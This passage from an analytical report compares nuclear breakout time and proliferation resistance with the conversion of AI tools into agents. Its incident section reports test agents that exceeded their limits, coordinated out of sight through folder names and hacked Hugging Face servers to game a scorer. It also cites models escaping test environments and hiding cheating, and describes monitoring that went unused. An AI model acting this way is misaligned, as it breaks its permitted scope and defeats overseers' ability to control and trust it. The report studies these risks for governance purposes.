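Finally, other governments cannot use the whole breakout time to respond. Heinonen divides it into detection time and action time, much like D and R in the test for timely detection. If Iran broke the rules openly, he expected the IAEA to notice within two weeks and its board to act one or two weeks later. If Iran concealed the work, inspectors would depend on particles collected at the plants. The first laboratory results would take at least two months, and a second set of samples and Iran's explanations would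 take at least another. With a breakout time of seven or eight months, he thought governments might have only three or four left to act. With the 2013 breakout time of two to three months, they would have had none.

### Two clocks for AI

An AI counterpart of breakout time needs the same four things: a start, an end, a way to detect the breach and a way to respond. People who discuss AI limits have two breaches in mind. In one, someone turns a permitted tool into an agent. In the other, a company or country that has agreed to stop at some level of capability secretly goes further.

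| | Tool to agent | Frozen frontier to a more capable system |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Someone with a permitted model decides to convert it | A party to a pause secretly resumes development |
| End | An agent that passes a stated test, such as finishing half of the programming tasks that take a skilled person an hour | A system more capable than the rival's frozen one, by a stated margin |
| Detection | Checks on server software and training records; almost nothing for a private copy | Checks on chips and data centres, whistleblowers, intelligence services |
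| Response | Close the account or shut down the servers; for published weights, pursue the people and seize computers | The rival resumes development, or governments impose sanctions |

Anyone with a suitable model can start the first clock, but only an organisation with a very large cluster can start the second. The first is therefore the main concern for a tool-only regime. If the regime also capped training compute, as Aguirre proposes, it would need to monitor the second as well, because companies would know how to train models beyond the cap.

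Inspectors estimating how long an AI model would take to become an agent face a problem much like that of Iran's unknown stock of nuclear material. A chat model already trained to use tools needs at most a day, while a strong model without that training needs one to six months. An inspector who doesn't know how the developer trained the model can't tell which figure applies. If the developer has published the weights, the inspector also doesn't know who has them.

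The two cases also differ in whose intent matters. Whether Iran breaks out depends on a handful of leaders, and other governments can bargain with them. A popular AI tool may have millions of users, so a regulator should assume that some of them will try to convert it into an agent.

### A worked example

Suppose a company legally trains a chat model with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, half of Aguirre's proposed cap. It has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and keeps them 40 per cent busy on average. The time for a training run is

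operations ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

The cluster performs 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, so the original run takes 1.25 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 145 days. The company then decides to turn the model into an agent. The table shows how long the conversion takes if it needs 1, 5 or 50 per cent as much compute as the original run.

| Compute for the conversion | On all 100,000 chips | On 5,000 chips |
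|---|---|---|
| 1% of the original run | About a day and a half | 29 days |
| 5% | 7 days | 145 days |
| 50% | 72 days | 4 years |

All three rows are realistic for some purpose. The first would cover most fine-tuning, and the second would cover a stage like DeepSeek's reasoning training. Reinforcement learning on the scale of Grok 4's would take longer than the time in the last row.

If inspectors visit once a month, the company could finish the smallest conversion about twenty times between visits. If it can leave 1 per cent of its chip time unexplained, it could also hide that conversion by spreading the work over 145 days. The largest conversion would keep every chip busy through at least two visits, and hiding it on 5,000 chips would take four years. On the first clock, inspectors therefore have a reasonable chance of catching a conversion only if it takes a large share of the original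 compute.

The calculation gives a lower limit on the time, as separative work does for uranium. Engineers must also build the training tasks, which may take months. The figure of 40 per cent utilisation may be optimistic too, because chips stand idle while simulated computers carry out the model's actions. But a company could build the tasks in advance and describe the work as safety testing. Breakout time measured from the decision to convert would then exclude those months.

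The owner of a model that needs only a scaffold to become an agent is in much the same position as Iran in 2022. The hard part is done, and only short steps remain.

### A pause in which the clock speeds up

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models breakout time for AI. Two countries agree to stop improving their AI systems but continue safety research, and one is six months ahead of the other. Breakout time here is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's frozen level if it secretly started improving its systems again.

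The follower has two ways to advance. It does its own research, and it learns from what the leader has already done, a process that Gan calls diffusion. In the simplest version of the model, its speed is

a + δG

where a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap in capability and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month through diffusion. If the leader stands still, the follower catches up after

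T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Diffusion slows as the gap closes because the follower has less left to learn. A follower that initially gets four-fifths of its progress from diffusion therefore needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag, compared with six months for one that keeps pace entirely through its own research.

In the full model, the follower's research also speeds up as compute grows. Gan assumes that the pause leaves chip production alone and that compute doubles every six months. He also assumes that four times the compute gives only twice the research speed, so the follower's research capacity doubles every year. The visible gap between the countries stays the same throughout the pause, but a follower that cheats later does so with more chips:

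| Month of the pause in which the follower cheats | Time it needs to catch up | Monitoring needed to deter it (findings per month) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 |

The last column comes from a game that Gan adds to the model. Each country values cooperation at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and an undetected breakout at 3.2. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other side restarts and both return to the open race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 per cent, because (0.32 × 1.0) + (0.68 × 3.2) is about 2.5, the value of cooperation.

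If findings arrive at random at a rate of m per month, the chance of at least one in a window of w months is 1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>. This reaches 32 per cent when mw is 0.383, so a shorter window requires more monitoring. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 for each finding per month, so neither will pay for more than 0.056 findings per month. Dividing 0.383 by that rate gives a critical window of 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below this window at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

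In this game, Gan's agreement makes cheating not worth the risk, but it doesn't give the other side much assurance of stopping it. At the required level of monitoring, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time. For a 90 per cent chance of catching it, the countries would need 0.19 findings per month even at the start of the pause, more than three times the rate they are willing to accept.

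### Which of Gan's numbers are assumptions

Gan is open about how little of the model rests on measurement:

- The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements that he takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Twelve months is thus something he puts into the model, not a finding.
- He assumes the growth of compute, its effect on research and the tenfold rise in research productivity as models improve. He also gives the leader a fixed window of 12 months.
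- He chooses the payoffs and the cost of monitoring. He says that no evidence guides the values he places on survival and on strategic control.
- The model implies that diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured it.

Small changes in these inputs move the last workable date a long way. Halving the cost of monitoring makes cooperation possible until month 31.8, and doubling it rules cooperation out from the start. In Gan's main case, the leader can restart immediately after a finding. If restarting takes one month, the last workable date falls from month 18.9 to 14.8, and if it takes two, to 10.9. A follower with as much compute as the leader but six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, which is shorter than the critical window from the start.

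He also questions whether catching up would matter. In his main case, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the frozen frontier, but the leader still reaches the model's final milestone first after the pause ends. Breakout therefore benefits the follower only if even a temporary lead is valuable, for instance because the follower can immediately use it against the leader.

Month 18.9 therefore deserves very little weight. The shrinking catch-up time deserves more weight, because it requires only that chips accumulate while capability stands still. A pause that also limited new chips would slow this shrinkage. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises its initial catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months, and with no growth the catch-up time would not shrink during the pause.

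The same growth would shorten the time a conversion takes. If the company in the worked example doubled its compute every six months, it would have 16 times as much after two years, and a conversion that took 72 days would take four and a half.

### Algorithmic progress

Chips are only half of the problem, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Uranium enrichment has no equivalent, since faster centrifuges don't reduce the separative work needed to produce a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium, which is the same as it was in 1945.

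Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given level of AI performance falls vary considerably. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, OpenAI, 2020) found that the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 image-recognition system had fallen by a factor of 44 in seven years, halving about every 16 months. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that it halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Both estimates predate the present generation of models, and neither measures progress in training agents.

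Even the interval in the second estimate leads to very different clocks. This is what would happen to the 145-day training run after two years, on the same 100,000 chips:

| Compute requirement halves every | Reduction after two years | Time for an equivalent run |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 3.3-fold | 44 days |
| 8 months | 8-fold | 18 days |
| 5 months | 28-fold | 5 days |

Gan's figures don't separately include gains from more efficient methods. He assumes that countries stop all capability research during the pause and that the catch-up time shrinks only because of new chips. If universities and companies elsewhere kept publishing more efficient methods, a cheat could use those too, and the catch-up time would shrink faster than in his table.

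A regulator would have to keep revising any estimate of AI breakout time, and the revisions would probably come late. Inspectors can count chips, at least in large clusters, but a new training method that shortens breakout time may stay secret within one company for months.

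## Proliferation resistance in reactors and in AI designs

A regulator who can't keep an estimate of breakout time up to date might prefer designs that are hard to convert. Nuclear engineers have pursued this idea since 1946. They call it proliferation resistance, which experts at an IAEA workshop in 2002 agreed to define as the characteristic of a nuclear energy system that impedes a state from diverting nuclear material, producing it in secret or misusing technology to get nuclear weapons.

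Part of a reactor's proliferation resistance is intrinsic, meaning it comes from the physics and engineering. Low-enriched uranium fuel provides some, as does a sealed core that nobody can open unnoticed. The rest is extrinsic and comes from the rules and institutions around the plant, such as safeguards agreements, inspections and export controls.

The Generation IV International Forum's *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* (2011) gives engineers a way to assess a design before anyone builds it. The forum is a group of countries that develop new reactor types together. Its analysts trace each pathway by which a state could get from the civilian system to a weapon, then rate the pathway on six measures. These are the example scales they suggest:

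| Measure | Example scale | Very low resistance | Very high resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | Chance that the attempt fails for technical reasons | Under 5% | Over 95% |
| Cost | Share of the state's yearly military budget | Under 5% | Over 100% |
| Time | From the first step to the last | Under 3 months | Over 30 years |
| Material type | How attractive the material is to a bomb maker | Highly enriched uranium | Low-enriched uranium |
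| Detection probability | Chance that safeguards reveal the attempt | Under 5% | Over 95% |
| Detection effort | Electricity output that one inspector-day can cover | Under 0.01 gigawatt-years | Over 0.3 gigawatt-years |

The first four measures depend mainly on the design, while the two detection measures also depend on the inspectors. A rating applies to a particular state, because a country with commercial centrifuges would find it easier to build a secret enrichment plant. The rating also assumes that the state tries to proliferate, so others have to estimate how likely that is.

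### Denaturing and later technical fixes

In March 1946 the US government published the Acheson-Lilienthal report, a plan for the international control of atomic energy. A board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote it for a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official. The report proposed that an international authority run the dangerous activities, such as enriching uranium and making plutonium, and that individual countries be free to pursue the safer ones.

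The list of safer activities depended partly on denaturing, which meant mixing bomb material with another isotope of the same element so that the mixture still worked as reactor fuel but not as an explosive. Because isotopes of one element are chemically almost identical, a state would need an isotope separation plant to remove the additive. The consultants acknowledged that a state could build one, but expected this to take a large effort and considerable skill.

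Within weeks the State Department published a more cautious statement from a group of Manhattan Project scientists. They thought denaturing would make a system of controls more flexible but could not by itself remove the danger of atomic war.

Denaturing works for uranium. If a plant dilutes weapon-grade uranium to 3.67 per cent uranium-235, a state needs about 63 SWU of enrichment to recover each kilogram. Denaturing has been disappointing for plutonium, because the obvious additive, plutonium-240, only makes a bomb harder to design. This isotope builds up in fuel that stays in a reactor for a long time. The Generation IV International Forum rates plutonium from ordinary power reactors "medium" for proliferation resistance, and notes that its scale reflects which material a state would prefer, not whether the material could be used in a bomb.

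Governments resumed the search for a technical answer in the 1970s. The IAEA ran the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation from 1977 to 1980, and the US Department of Energy ran a similar programme. Both looked for ways to produce nuclear power that would be less useful for weapons. According to the forum, they concluded that no technical arrangement would be immune to misuse by a state determined to get a bomb.

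Some later reprocessing schemes leave the plutonium mixed with other heavy elements and some of the fission products. Cochran accepts that this should make the plutonium harder for an insider to steal. He sees no significant added barrier to a state, which could take the mixture to a small secret hot cell (a shielded room where technicians work by remote control) and extract enough plutonium for a bomb in a few days. The other elements add little mass, so the state would have little extra material to move.

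Leaving the plutonium in the spent fuel helps much more. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge study of a crude reprocessing plant that a state might build in a hurry. The plant could start operating four to six months after construction began and produce its first 10 kg of plutonium metal about a week later. A Sandia National Laboratories study estimated a lead time of about eight months with six technicians. Both estimates are theoretical and far below the ten years that real reprocessing programmes took on average. Even so, other governments would have months instead of days to respond.

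A resistant design increases C, the conversion time, in the test D + R < C. The extra months help only if somebody is looking for the secret plant and other governments are ready to act. If inspectors never find the plant, D has no limit, and the state still finishes, a few months later.

Engineers still have good reason to rate designs without giving credit for safeguards, because otherwise a poor design with many inspectors might look as good as a better one with few. The UK National Nuclear Laboratory (2019) compares systems this way, although it expects operators to apply safeguards in every case. The IAEA's *Technical Features to Enhance Proliferation Resistance of Nuclear Energy Systems* (2010) also concentrates on intrinsic features, but it surveys new designs without ranking them.

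### Resistance built into an AI system

The simplest intrinsic feature for AI is a narrow domain. A protein-structure predictor lacks most of what an agent needs, and running it in a loop does not add what is missing. Developers may also be able to make narrow models from general ones by *distillation*, in which they train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, restricted in this case to a single field. The smaller model then has some of the larger one's skill in, say, chemistry, without its general knowledge. However, the developer still has the larger model, which is the one worth converting into an agent.

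Developers could also train a general model without giving it goals. Scientist AI, described below, is the most ambitious plan of this kind. A more modest plan is to leave out the practice on long tasks that teaches models to be reliable agents.

The third feature would be in the hardware. A lock could make a chip run only approved models, in these steps:

1. An approving body examines a model and computes a fingerprint of its weights, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file.
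2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret digital key.
3. Before running any model, the chip computes the fingerprint again and checks the signature.
4. If they don't match, the chip refuses to run the model.

A lock like this would block every fine-tuned copy, however small the change, whereas tamper-resistant training has so far failed against determined attackers. But it would not stop scaffolds, which don't change the weights and run on ordinary processors. Older chips would lack the lock, and someone with physical possession of a newer chip could try to disable it. The lock is also only partly intrinsic, since somebody has to decide which models to approve.

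### Resistance from rules and access

The main extrinsic measure is hosted access. Customers send text to the developer's servers and get text back. They never receive the weights, and the developer can limit how they use the model.

Suppose an agent calls the model 50 times to complete a task. If the company allows each customer 100 messages a day, the agent can finish only two tasks, while a person chatting would rarely notice the limit. Customers could open more accounts, so the company would have to check identities. The limit would also annoy customers who don't want agents but have thousands of documents to summarise.

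Hosted access works only if the company keeps the weights secure, since a thief with a copy would escape every limit. The company can also monitor use by looking for accounts that send messages day and night or paste in one error report after another, though this would catch careless users more often than careful ones. Finally, governments can license the companies that hold strong models and make the licence conditional on all these precautions. The power to withdraw a licence matters because the company itself may be the one that wants an agent.

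### How a Scientist AI would work

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a powerful general AI that is not an agent. In June 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it, as Booth reported in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy* (2025).

The proposal starts from three components of agency, each a matter of degree:

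- **Intelligence** is the ability to acquire knowledge, reason with it and use it.
- **Affordances** are the actions available to a system. A person who is completely paralysed may be very intelligent but has almost none.
- **Goal-directedness** is a preference for one outcome over another when everything else is equal. A chess program has it because it prefers winning to losing.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI could cause the loss of human control they fear only if it had intelligence, goals and the ability to act, so removing any one of these would prevent most of the danger. Their proposed design, Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence but is meant to have no goals, and its only action is to report a probability. They restrict both goals and actions because agency comes in degrees and a single safeguard might fail.

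The system has two parts. A *world model* proposes theories that could explain the data, and an *inference machine* uses them to answer questions. The weight of each theory follows Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

The first factor on the right is higher for theories that fit the data well. The second favours short theories, and falls by half for every extra bit needed to write the theory down. To find the probability of an answer Y to a question X, the inference machine averages over all the theories:

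P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but one gives a 90 per cent chance that a new drug will harm patients and the other gives 2 per cent. The system should answer 46 per cent, the average. Ordinary training might produce a model based on either theory, and a model based on the second would be confident that the drug is safe when it could be wrong.

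No computer could sum over every possible theory, so a neural network would learn to approximate the result, partly by training on examples that the world model generates. As of 2025, researchers had tried the necessary methods only on specialised theories short enough for networks much smaller than the leading models. LawZero therefore also had a short-term plan to fine-tune an existing language model to estimate the risk of other systems' actions.

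Scientist AI would also treat text differently from a language model. A language model trained on the sentence "this medicine is safe" learns that people write such sentences. Scientist AI would record that a particular author wrote the sentence, and treat the medicine's safety as a separate, unknown fact that might help explain why the author wrote it. Bengio and colleagues want to avoid imitation because a model that imitates the people who wrote its training text may acquire their goals, including self-preservation.

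### Guards against emerging agency

A system that nobody designed as an agent might still turn into one during training. Bengio and colleagues have several defences against this:

- **Fixed training data.** The training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, so the system gains nothing by influencing events.
- **One right answer.** Each question has a single correct probability, which leaves no room to choose an answer for its consequences. If a question's premises contradict each other, any answer could count as correct, so the system should reject it.
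- **Hypothetical questions.** Users can ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. This avoids self-fulfilling predictions, such as an election forecast that changes the result.
- **No memory.** The system starts afresh with every question and can't pursue a plan from one to the next.
- **A preference for short theories.** A theory with a hidden agenda takes longer to write down. Ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely.

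A second copy of the system would also estimate whether releasing an answer could cause harm, and would withhold the answer if the risk was too high.

These defences are plausible, but most of them describe an ideal system that has finished learning, and a real one would only come close. The danger is a predictor with small errors that happen to work together, for example by underestimating the risk of every step in a harmful plan. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address this case with a mathematical proof. They group possible predictors by the overall size of their errors and show that, under certain conditions,

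chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ largest share of dangerous predictors in any group × the factor by which training can increase that share

For illustration, if the share were one in a trillion and training could increase it up to a thousandfold, the chance would be at most one in a billion. Bengio and colleagues argue that the share must be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that training should increase it only by a small factor because nothing in training indicates which errors would be harmful.

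The inequality is easy to establish, but the conclusion depends on whether both quantities are small. The 2026 design is also incomplete. It requires a process that converts ordinary text into records of who claimed what, and the paper specifies what that process must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. The safety guarantee covers only dangers that the system could infer from its data.

### Converting a Scientist AI

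The 2025 proposal is frank about conversion. Bengio and colleagues write that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent "intentionally or inadvertently" by putting it in a loop with software that carries out its answers. In practice the program might look like this:

1. List some possible actions. An ordinary language model could do this.
2. For each one, ask Scientist AI for the probability that it leads to the goal, given everything observed so far.
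3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Add the result to the observations and start again.

This is Karnofsky's short program from 2012, run in a loop, with Scientist AI doing the calculation. If the program considered 20 actions at each of 50 steps, it would query Scientist AI 1,000 times.

The guards against emerging agency would not stop the program. Scientist AI has no memory or goals, but the program supplies the history each time and applies the user's goal in step 3. The agent becomes more capable as the predictions improve.

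The check for harmful answers is more of an obstacle, at least for harmful goals. In the 2026 design, it is part of the software around the predictor, which also controls whether an answer is released. Someone with the weights could leave that software out, which is less work than removing a chatbot's refusals by fine-tuning. Because the check screens for harm, it also isn't designed to stop an agent that books flights or fixes software.

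Bengio and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem. They call for legislation, international treaties and security around the system. They also mention hostile conversion as one reason humanity might eventually need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself. The 2026 proof does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on the predictor.

Bengio also intends to carry out a conversion himself. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the same kind of mathematics could produce an agent with similar guarantees. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a more limited arrangement, in which the predictor supervises a separate agent. If the agent proposes to install a software patch, for instance, the predictor forecasts the consequences. Even this system would need independent checks and operational controls.

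Nuclear engineers would class most of this work as safety, which the Generation IV International Forum treats as a separate goal from proliferation resistance. A reactor that can't melt down may still make plutonium for its owner. Likewise, a Scientist AI that never develops a goal of its own might still provide the intelligence for someone else's agent. The proposal could be very valuable for preventing accidents, but it does little to stop a person who has the model's weights and wants to build an agent.

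### Three AI designs on the six measures

The forum's measures apply fairly well to AI if "material type" becomes "model type", meaning how useful the model would be as the core of an agent. Detection effort becomes the number of users that one inspector can cover in a day.

The ratings below are rough judgements based on the conversion costs given earlier, and the forbidden object is the same general agent. Both general models, like the leading ones, have already learned to use tools. A high rating means high resistance.

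| Measure | Narrow predictor, converted by anyone | Hosted chatbot, converted by a customer | Hosted chatbot, converted by its developer | Open-weight general model, converted by anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | High | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| Cost | High | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| Time | Low to medium | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| Model type | Very high | Very low | Very low | Very low |
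| Detection probability | Medium | Medium | Low | Very low |
| Detection effort | High | High | Medium | Very low |

The ratings for time use the forum's scale, on which AI designs rate poorly. Even building a new language model to go with a narrow predictor, which would take six months to two years, rates only "low" to "medium".

The hosted chatbot and the open-weight model get the same ratings on the first four measures, and they might have the same weights. An evaluator who, like the UK National Nuclear Laboratory, gave no credit for safeguards could not distinguish them. The hosted chatbot's only advantage is that the company can monitor its customers and an inspector can monitor the company.

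Scientist AI would be much like the hosted chatbot if LawZero kept the weights, or the open-weight model if LawZero published them. Scientist AI might be slightly harder to convert into an agent than a chatbot is, because it answers with probabilities and the user needs another program to suggest actions.

The narrow predictor has the highest ratings, but they partly reflect how easy it is to get an agent another way. Nobody who wanted a general agent would start from a protein-structure predictor when they could download a chat model. The Generation IV International Forum's official goal, that new reactors be "the least desirable route" to weapons material, has the same problem. A design can meet that goal just because an easier route exists elsewhere. A regulator might approve one narrow tool after another, each with excellent ratings, without making agents any harder to get.

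### Owners, customers and thieves

Nuclear specialists use "proliferation resistance" for obstacles to misuse by the state that hosts the plant, and "physical protection" for defenses against thieves and saboteurs. The Generation IV International Forum has a separate set of three measures for physical protection. The same feature can work well against one kind of adversary and badly against the other. Highly radioactive plutonium might kill a thief who carries it off in a bag, but a state has shielded rooms and trained staff to handle it.

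An AI developer is in the same position as a state that hosts a reactor. It owns the weights and the servers, employs people who can retrain the model, and can switch off its own monitoring. Message limits and identity checks do not stop it from converting a tool into an agent. A hardware lock would stop it only if someone else held the key that approves models, because otherwise the developer could approve its own agent.

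The developer could also copy the declared system at a secret site, as the forum's analysts worry a state might do with nuclear equipment. Copying is easier for the developer, which only has to put a file on undeclared servers, while a state has to build new centrifuges. Inspectors who examine the declared servers might then find only an ordinary chatbot.

A customer of a hosted service is much easier to restrain, because their agent stops working as soon as the company closes the account. Hosted access is therefore a good defence against misuse by customers, provided the company wants to enforce its rules.

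Theft is a worse problem in AI than in nuclear power. A thief who steals plutonium mixed with fission products still needs a hot cell and a bomb design, while one who steals the weights of a strong general model needs only rented chips and a free program. The thief can then retrain the model as freely as the developer can, without the inspectors who monitor the developer. Encrypting the weights so that only particular chips can read them would make a stolen copy useless unless the thief also obtained the key or the chips, but it would not restrain the developer, who has both.

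If the developer is the one who might convert the model into an agent, the most useful intrinsic feature is probably that the model was never trained to act. Suppose converting such a model would take three months and inspectors would notice the new training within one month. Governments would then have at least two months to respond. If the developer had already trained the model to use tools, the conversion would take a day at most, and the agent would be finished before the inspectors arrived.

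## Whether agency is the right counterpart of the weapon

A nuclear bomb is dangerous in anyone's hands, but an agent may do nothing more than file expense claims. Inspectors who arrive after an agent is finished have therefore failed only if that agent is dangerous. Using the distance from tool to agent as the counterpart of nuclear latency assumes that any finished agent is dangerous, as any finished bomb is.

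### What makes a bomb a good thing to ban

A rule that bans one thing and permits its close relatives works best if the banned thing meets four conditions:

1. People can recognise it. Inspectors and courts can agree on whether they are looking at one.
2. It is harmful by function. It does damage when it works as intended, and not only when it fails.
3. It has little civilian use, so a ban costs most people nothing.
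4. The permitted form lacks it. A power reactor does not contain a small bomb.

The nuclear bomb meets all four, although the third once looked doubtful because American and Soviet engineers in the 1960s hoped to dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosions. The NPT covers "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons, since a device built for digging could also be used as a weapon.

Agency fits the role of the forbidden technology much less well than a nuclear weapon does. An agent is hard to recognise, because different definitions classify the same chatbot differently. An agent that works as intended may also be harmless, for example when it books a flight, and agents are already in wide civilian use.

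The fourth condition is more contested. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. On this view, nobody can reliably produce a strong AI that is also a docile tool. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on programming tasks and, according to users, sometimes hid the cheating.

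Both models could run commands through the software they were using, so they were already agents by most definitions. The examples are good evidence that agents exceed their instructions, but not that a chatbot becomes an agent on its own. Still, the supplement's more general point is plausible. Long, hard tasks reward initiative, and a model that has learned to take initiative keeps that habit in its weights even if its developer sells it as a chatbot.

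### The case for agency

There is still one strong reason to treat agency as the counterpart of the weapon. As Bengio and colleagues argue in their case for Scientist AI, people can lose control of an AI only if it has goals and can act on them.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts the dangers of AI by cause. Misuse occurs when people deliberately use AI to do harm. Misalignment occurs when an AI pursues something its makers did not intend. Systemic risks, such as mass unemployment, come from the way AI fits into society and do not require any single system to misbehave. Agency matters most for misalignment, which has no real nuclear equivalent because a bomb does not act on its own.

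### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a website that distributes many open-weight models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives its own account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by three outside researchers: two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research.

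OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a particular software flaw to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. About 95 per cent of those that later joined the attack used an internal research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on public sale.

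Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the permitted way. This is what followed:

1. On 8 July, one of them found that it could create folders in Artifactory, a program that the agents used to install software. Other agents could read the folder names, so it used a name to ask for help.
2. Within hours, over 50 agents were exchanging messages in this way. They worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but a paper about ExploitGym led them to expect that the scorer would also check how they had got it.
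3. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The agents began looking on Hugging Face for clues about the scorer.
4. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal other data. Another agent then managed to run its own commands on the company's servers, and hundreds joined in.
5. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in.

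About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found the flag. They could have submitted the calculated flags on the first day.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and their instructions limited them to the intended flaw. In some of their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside the task. One agent held back, then went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part.

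OpenAI concludes that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Such harm requires agency. A chatbot with the same weights might have explained the attack to someone, but a person would have had to carry it out. The incident also suggests that agents can cause this harm without a malicious goal, since these agents were only trying to pass a test.

### How far the incident supports the case

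The intrusion is much weaker evidence that agency is harmful by function. OpenAI ran the test without many of the protections it gives to customers' systems. It later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that its production software and instructions could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. The model was an agent in both conditions, so agency cannot explain the difference.

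The agents were also unusually likely to cause this kind of trouble. They had strong hacking skills, a hacking task and enough computing time to continue for days. OpenAI had also unintentionally rewarded some elaborate cheating during training. Few of these conditions apply to an agent that answers customers' emails.

Weak containment also played a large part. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board. OpenAI says its system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted it more than a day before the breach, but it was not using the system on these tests.

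The outside investigation was also limited. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI on seven agreed questions, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training. The company could remove non-public information from their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". Those agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

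The two accounts differ slightly on why the agents acted as they did. OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions to the tasks, while METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. Either way, the incident is strong evidence that very capable agents can do serious harm without being told to. It provides little evidence about the agents that most businesses use.

### Tools in human hands

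If tools could do as much harm as agents, banning agency would leave much of the danger in place. Researchers have tested this for persuasion and biology, with different results.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders in 18,978 online conversations. The humans included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had time to prepare and could win cash bonuses. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. Relative to a chat about something unrelated, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the chatbots moved it by 4.6 points more.

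In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the chatbot by 21.3 pence.

The chatbots' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the chatbots to human length and speed, the chatbots did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

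When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again, typically ten months later, the chatbots' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. One conversation with a chatbot is therefore unlikely to change an election, though nobody knows what repeated conversations would do.

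These chatbots could only send text, so most tool-only rules would permit them. But they also pursued an aim over several turns and adjusted to the replies. A tool is supposed to leave decisions to a person, and formally these did, since each participant decided whether to donate. The participants, though, had not set the chatbots' aim. A definition written for tools like a route planner, where the user both sets the aim and makes the decision, does not handle this case well.

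The evidence from biology is more reassuring. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had leading language models with their safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that was not statistically significant.

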